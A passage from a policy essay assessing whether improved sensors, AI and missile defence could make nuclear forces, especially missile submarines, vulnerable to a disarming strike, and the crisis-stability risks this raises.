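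Range is especially hard to extend for magnetometers, which detect the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a bachelor's thesis at MIT, explains that this distortion weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive would reach only slightly more than twice as far. Stefanick puts the present range at about 1 km. Reaching 10 km would take a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive, and reaching 20 km, the low end of the "tens of kilometres" that Stupples considers possible in theory, would take one 8,000 times as sensitive. Coy adds that a more sensitive instrument would still have to distinguish a submarine from natural magnetic noise.

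Lasers fired from satellites can detect objects in the upper ocean, and China has a research programme to develop them. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times as it passed overhead, which implies a laser of about 2 kilowatts. That laser would cover only a single line about as wide as the submarine, so searching a strip 10 km wide would take about a thousand times the power, or 2 megawatts. Clouds, which cover 50–80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, would still block the beam.

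Radar satellites can sometimes detect the faint surface pattern left by a submarine's wake. In Chinese simulations, the chance of detection fell sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong. Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) on patrol normally stay slow and deep. A nuclear-powered attack submarine chasing one through shallow water may have to move faster and closer to the surface, so the radar could be more useful for protecting SSBNs than for hunting them.

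Combining sensors is better than relying on any one of them. Stefanick agrees that software can follow fainter targets if it pools the sensors' raw data before deciding whether anything is there. But this requires moving large amounts of data, which is difficult underwater. Stupples's surface vessels could send the data by satellite instead, but they would be easy for an enemy to see and attack.

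### How long a search takes

Stefanick works through an example that could apply to either Russia or China. Five SSBNs are hiding in 3 million square kilometres of sea, each in its own region of 600,000 square kilometres. The United States knows the boundaries and sends two SSNs into each region. Each SSN detects everything within 10 km on either side and moves at 10 km/h to stay quiet. Together, the two SSNs would sweep 9,600 square kilometres a day and cover their region in about 63 days.

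If the SSBNs stayed still, the Americans would find all of them in that time. But an SSBN that moves may wander into water that the SSNs have already searched. The chance of finding it after t days is then

P = 1 − exp(−t/T)

where T is the 62.5 days needed to cover the region once. The probability keeps rising but never reaches 100%. Finding each SSBN with 95% probability takes about 180 days. The chance of finding all five within 60 days is only about 10%, and there is a 28% chance of finding just one or two.

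The table extends this example to longer detection ranges. Stefanick did not calculate these cases, but they follow from his formula.

| Detection range | Chance of finding all five in 60 days | Time for a 95% chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km (Stefanick's assumption) | about 10% | 286 days |
| 14 km (3 decibels better, spherical spreading) | 23% | 203 days |
| 20 km (3 decibels better, cylindrical spreading) | 45% | 143 days |
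| 100 km (20 decibels better if spherical, 10 if cylindrical) | over 99% | 29 days |

Doubling the range makes a large difference to a search lasting two months. A surprise attack is much harder, because to have a 95% chance of finding all five submarines within one day, the Americans would need to search nearly 300 times as fast as in the original example. With the same sonar and speed, that would take almost 2,900 SSNs. The US Navy had 50 in 2022.

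The example favors the searcher because it assumes no false alarms, no decoys and no one hunting the SSNs. The SSNs would also have to keep following each SSBN they found while the search for the others continued. If they sank the first one immediately, the remaining crews and their government might learn that the attack had begun.

### Trailing from port

The best reply to this calculation is that a navy can wait outside the enemy's port and follow each SSBN as it leaves, instead of searching the ocean. The United States did this to Soviet submarines during the Cold War, as Long and Green documented and Lieber and Press emphasised. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." A country's submarines can therefore become vulnerable even if its enemy has no new kind of sensor.

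Trailing worked because American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones and could hear them from further away. A nuclear-powered attack submarine (SSN) following by passive sonar has to move around its target to estimate the distance, often travelling faster than the target, without being heard. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. The United States also has fewer SSNs available for trailing, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

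Underwater drones lack the endurance to follow an SSBN throughout its patrol. In a Chinese study, a large drone with an improved power source had a range of 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, or about twelve days of travel. At twice that speed, it would last little more than a day. SSBNs patrol for months, so several drones would have to take turns. Stefanick calculates that if each drone could signal only 10 km to its replacement, following SSBNs through 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026), also describes "basic problems of physics" that limit the range, speed and communications of such drones.

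### Guarded waters

Russia and China also make trailing more dangerous by keeping their SSBNs in bastions, areas near home that their ships, aircraft, mines and seabed sensors protect. An SSN that enters a bastion has to search for an SSBN while the defender searches for the SSN. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely to find the SSN in a given hour as the SSN is to find an SSBN, there is a 75% chance that the defender will find the SSN before it finds an SSBN. Adding more defensive sensors raises that chance.

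Even after an SSN finds an SSBN, the SSBN can lead it past a known sensor. Cold War analysts called removing such followers "delousing". The defender can use active sonar freely because it does not need to hide, and it can place silent receivers far from the source of the pulse. The defender can also send out decoys. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat, with a range of about 1,400 km, that imitates a submarine and lays a false trail.

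For similar reasons, Stefanick expects AI to help the defender more than the intruder. Sensors fixed in home waters can record the same background for years, and the defender knows where its own vessels were at the time, so it has plenty of labelled training data, much more than an intruder has. Generative AI could also make decoys more convincing, although replaying a recording of a real submarine already works fairly well.

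Stefanick's paper was ready for release in early 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then, so his finding that the published algorithms struggle with faint signals may be out of date. His argument about training data should hold up better, because it depends on who controls the water. But that control could change in a long war, because the United States could attack the sensors, ships and aircraft that make a bastion safe.

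### Three fleets

American SSBNs are the least exposed. They are probably the quietest in the world and can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, so they don't need a bastion. Stefanick expects them to remain essentially invulnerable at sea for at least the next twenty years, though the US Navy still guards them as they leave port. Even if a rival could hear them from 10 km away, searching their patrol areas would take about ten times as long as the search in his example.

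Russia's newer Borei-class SSBNs may be nearly as quiet as American ones. They patrol mainly in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, where Russia can defend them. But now that Finland has joined NATO, their northern bases lie within 200 km of alliance territory, which makes their departures easier to watch.

Chinese SSBNs are probably the most exposed, although public estimates of their noise differ. In 2009, US naval intelligence judged the Jin class easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. Chinese sources had described the Jin as about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class, and China has improved the design since. China is also building layers of sensors inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Erickson (2026) describes China's ability to hunt submarines there as uneven but improving.

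James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese SSBNs were already too quiet for the navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis began. He wanted an American submarine to follow each one from the start of its patrol. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would also need its submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect its carriers, so it would have to decide how many it could spare to follow SSBNs.

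## Whether better sensing could add up to a disarming strike

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the victim's silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines almost simultaneously. If it sank every submarine first, the victim could still fire its silo-based missiles. Progress against one kind of weapon therefore matters less than it seems to when analysts study that weapon alone.

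Suppose the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying every silo, and separately the same chance of destroying every mobile launcher and every submarine. If these outcomes are independent, the chance of complete success is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so something would survive about one time in seven. If they are not independent, the chance of complete success is still between 85% and 95%.

A 95% chance of destroying a whole group of launchers is very hard to achieve. If the victim has 40 launchers, the attacker needs about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

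A disarming strike could fail if it missed a single submarine. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Even a tenth of that maximum could destroy several cities. A Chinese submarine would be less of a threat to the United States, because even China's newest submarine-launched missile can't reach most of the American mainland from the protected waters near China, according to CSIS.

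### Before the victim can fire

A country under attack may launch on warning, firing its missiles after satellites or radars detect the attack but before the warheads land. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at Carnegie, points out in *Optimal Deterrence* (2025) that Russia has long been able to do this and that the Pentagon thinks China is well on the way. He complains that advocates of damage limitation usually leave this problem out of their analysis. Better sensing doesn't solve it, because the attacker already knows where the silos are.

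The attacker can try to shorten the warning. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the mainland United States and Russia or China. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, calculates in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a submarine-launched missile on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. He thinks leaders need at least fifteen minutes to assess an attack and order a reply. But some of China's silo fields lie deep inland, so American submarines would have to fire from close to the Chinese coast, where China is building up its sensors. All the warheads would also have to arrive within the ten minutes, because the first explosions would confirm the attack.

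Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, concludes that a strike would be easiest "out of the blue" in peacetime, when mobile launchers would be in their garrisons, bombers at their airfields and most submarines in port. China usually has only one of its six missile submarines on patrol. A surprise attack therefore depends less on tracking than much of the debate suggests. But a government has the least reason to take such a risk in peacetime. In a crisis it might have a stronger motive, but the launchers and submarines would probably have dispersed.

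Recent wars show how vulnerable parked weapons can be. In 2025, Ukraine hid small drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases and used them to attack about 40 aircraft. CSIS cites estimates that the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers. The operation took 18 months to prepare and left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched.

### How few survivors still deter

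Acton reports Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024 and will pass 1,000 by 2030. The table shows how many warheads would survive if an attacker destroyed a given share of the arsenal.

| Chinese warheads | 90% destroyed | 95% destroyed | 99% destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (about 2020) | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 600 (2024) | 60 | 30 | 6 |
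| 1,000 (projected for 2030) | 100 | 50 | 10 |

Some of these warheads are for missiles that can't reach the United States, so the table overstates the danger to American cities. But the table still shows how a growing arsenal can cancel out an attacker's progress. Destroying 99% of 1,000 warheads leaves 10, the same number as destroying 95% of 200.

According to the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, the difference between 60 surviving weapons and 6 hardly matters, because no political aim is worth losing even a few cities. Supporters of damage limitation, including Lieber and Press, think it matters a lot. They argue that a leader who expected to lose two cities instead of twenty would be more willing to risk war for an ally, and that adversaries would know this. Acton replies that no achievable strike would limit the damage enough to make war significantly more desirable to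 a US president.

Whether a small surviving force deters an attack depends largely on what the attacking leader expects to happen without one. Six surviving warheads would probably deter a leader who expected peace otherwise, but in a crisis they might not deter one who believed that 600 were about to arrive anyway.

### Command networks and missile defence

An attacker could also try to prevent surviving weapons from receiving the order to fire. Acton and Panda (2026) suggest in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that new technology may threaten American command and control even more than it threatens the weapons. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to contribute. Even a few hours' delay would give the attacker time to hunt for weapons it had missed.

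But these networks have many backups. The American system has more than 150 components, and some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions for retaliation if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the target might mistake the test for the start of a war.

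Missile defence would have to intercept the warheads that survived the strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Suppose China had 30 warheads left, about the most in the CSIS estimate for mobile launchers described above. If the United States spread its interceptors as evenly as possible among them, about ten warheads would get through, even if China used no decoys.

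Golden Dome, the missile defence programme President Trump announced in 2025, is meant to do much better, partly by putting interceptors in orbit. They would hit missiles while the engines were still burning, before most warheads and decoys separated. But each interceptor would spend most of its time too far from the launch sites to hit a missile. Stein, Lewis and Lair estimate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. It would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and about a fifth of the interceptors would need replacing every year.

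Their method also shows that an opponent could respond by shortening its missiles' burn time. Russia's Topol missile burns for 186 seconds. If the defence needs 45 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, an interceptor travelling at 4 km per second can reach a missile up to 564 km away. A missile that burned for only 100 seconds, which the physicist Richard Garwin thought feasible in 1990, would cut this reach to 220 km. Since the area covered depends on the square of the reach, the defence would need more than six times as many interceptors. AI might shorten the delay to 15 seconds, but the defence would still need nearly three times as many interceptors as it would against the Topol with a 45-second delay.

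A country could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a state could smuggle a weapon into a port. These alternatives would take time to prepare, so they would help little if a country discovered its vulnerability only when the attack began.

### If AI makes the hardware cheap

Pimpale mainly argues that AI could do more by speeding up engineering than by analysing sensor data. On this view, an attacker could already meet most of the requirements for a disarming strike if it could afford enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors. AI would make them affordable by automating design, testing and paperwork.

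Pimpale explains the consequences with a cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset a given amount of spending by the other. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defender has the advantage. Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough AI lead could build the necessary systems, including about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, in two to five years. He sets his scenario in the mid-2030s.

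AI's progress in research makes this argument hard to dismiss. Pimpale cites a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, on which the AI systems available when he wrote in 2026 could complete hour-long tasks with 80% accuracy. That task length had been growing exponentially, and he expected AI to complete multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. He adds that AI has started to make new discoveries in mathematics and physics. But success at software and theory is weak evidence about how fast anyone can test and build satellites. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up a project once people could not run the experiments fast enough.

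Pimpale's own cost figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At the two American launch companies he examined, research and administration account for 49–69% of spending. Eliminating all of that spending would cut total costs by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require production and launch costs to fall by about 70–80%. He thinks the companies could save a lot on components, since a navigation sensor that sells for $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But an order for 100,000 interceptors would spread the design costs over many units even without AI, so automating the design would save less on each one.

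Launch costs would remain large, but they do not rule out Pimpale's scenario. Stein and colleagues put the commercial price of a Falcon 9 launch at about $4,200 per kilogram. At that price, launching 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost $420 billion, plus about $84 billion a year for replacements. At SpaceX's reported internal cost of $857 per kilogram, these figures would fall to about $86 billion and $17 billion a year, which a superpower could afford.

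The number of interceptors needed for each missile is a more serious objection. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At $100,000 each, that is $160 million of interceptors against a $1 million missile. The ratio improves for the defender if the missiles are spread over a large country, because different interceptors will be within reach of each launch site. But a state that could fire many missiles at once from a small area would still have a large cost advantage.

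### Time, secrecy and deception

Pimpale's scenario also depends on how far the leading country is ahead. He estimated the American lead over China in AI at seven months, much less than the two to five years he allows for building the new weapons. China would therefore have similar AI long before the United States finished building them, unless the lead grew. He thinks it might, because the leading country could use its AI to improve its AI, and governments might stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies.

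*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China even if it were first to develop AI that matches people at most tasks, because China could use its own AI to strengthen its forces. The essay is much less reassuring about Russia and the smaller nuclear states. Russia has no comparable AI industry, so its arsenal would only protect it for a time.

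Nuclear forces take a long time to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A defender would have to rely on quicker measures, such as tunnels, decoys and a higher state of alert.

Whether the defender reacted in time would depend partly on whether it could see the attacker's sensing improve. Thousands of new satellites or a network of ocean sensors would be obvious for years before an attack. Winter-Levy points out that better analysis of data a country already collects could remain secret, so a rival might not know it had become vulnerable. That danger is real for launchers and submarines that existing sensors already detect briefly, but smaller for those the sensors miss.

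AI can also help a defender hide. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues, as Lalwani explains in the interview, that states could use it to plan deceptions that offset better detection. A defender could work out which movements and decoys would best fool an enemy's software. It could also stage misleading exercises so that the enemy trains its software on false patterns. Geist's argument is convincing where the defender has good AI. A weaker state would have to rely more on simple methods such as netting and covered roads, which may still work well.

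Finally, the attacker could test a missile or follow one submarine, but it could never rehearse destroying an entire nuclear force. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust that an AI system had found all of China's weapons. Even if it had, this would be hard to prove, because the most important evidence would be the absence of any undetected weapons.

### The danger of feeling vulnerable

A state may take dangerous precautions if it merely believes its weapons are vulnerable. It can build more of them, prepare to launch on warning or send its launchers out of their garrisons. It can also let lower-ranking officers order a launch if the leaders are killed. Each step makes retaliation more likely after a real attack, but some also raise the risk of a launch by mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that governments on a higher state of alert would have to take ambiguous signs of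 an attack more seriously.

Acton is especially worried about crises. If China dispersed its launchers to protect them, the United States might think China was about to fire and so attack first. An American strike on a handful of silos, intended as a limited warning, could look like the start of an attempt to destroy the whole force. Ordinary military operations could have a similar effect. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that the American way of fighting makes attacks on an enemy's nuclear command systems more likely, even in a conventional war that Washington wants to keep limited.

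China is the best current test of whether fear of a disarming strike drives a build-up. CSIS expects China to have 350 new silos by the 2030s, and finds growing concern in Chinese strategic writing about American non-nuclear weapons. But silos are an odd choice for a country that wants its missiles to survive, because in CSIS's model an American strike in 2035 would leave at most two or three of the missiles in them, even if China had filled every silo.

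The silos make more sense if their purpose is to use up American warheads. Attacking 350 silos with two warheads each would take 700. Acton and Panda put the number of deployed American warheads at about 1,800. If the United States kept half of them to deter Russia, it would have about 200 left for everything else in China. Li calculated that an attack would need 8 to 16 warheads per mobile launcher, so those 200 would cover only 12 to 25 launchers, provided the United States knew where they were.

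Silos would also suit a country that planned to launch on warning. The Pentagon says China now keeps some missiles on alert with their warheads attached, and Acton reports that Russia is helping China with early-warning technology. But China had only three early-warning satellites when CSIS made its assessment, so it may not yet be able to rely on launching on warning.

Other motives are plausible too. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes experts as divided over whether China is responding to American missile defences and precision weapons or pursuing more aggressive aims. National Institute for Public Policy (2024) adds that Chinese leaders may see a large arsenal as a mark of great-power status or a source of national strength. The evidence fits a fear of American attack, but it also fits these other motives. It is even weaker evidence that AI in particular caused the build-up, since the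 Chinese concerns that CSIS and Carnegie describe are about missile defence and conventional weapons.

### Whether to pursue damage limitation

Charles Glaser, a political scientist at MIT, disagrees with Lieber and Press about the value of stronger American counterforce capabilities. In *The end of MAD?* (2025), he introduced a set of studies of new technology and nuclear retaliation, including those by Fetter and Sankaran and by Stefanick discussed above. He concluded that American prospects for limiting damage were "poor and declining".

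Glaser's case is economic as well as technological. *Variable MADness*, an essay on the debate, summarises his view that a capable superpower can offset a rival's very large investments in offensive weapons with modest investments in its own retaliatory force. If he is right, the United States would spend a great deal without becoming much safer. The argument is strong for Russia and China, which can afford more launchers, warheads and decoys, but weaker for North Korea, which has fewer resources and less territory to hide its weapons in.

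The United States is also poorly placed for such a race. Acton estimates that it could deploy about 1,000 more warheads from storage fairly quickly, but that further large increases would probably have to wait until the early 2040s, which would give China and Russia time to respond. Acton accepts that saving some lives in a nuclear war would matter, but thinks counterforce puts more lives at risk by making a large nuclear war more likely.

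Acton therefore wants the United States to stop targeting Russian and Chinese nuclear forces and aim only at conventional forces and the industries that support them. In a crisis, it could also avoid trailing missile submarines or flying surveillance aircraft over launcher patrol areas. This would make it harder to fight a conventional war, and Acton admits that Beijing and Moscow would doubt the promise at first. He expects them to take it more seriously if the United States did not enlarge its arsenal as theirs grew. But the United States would still have the sensors and precision weapons it had bought for conventional war, so Chinese and Russian planners would have reason to keep preparing for an American strike.
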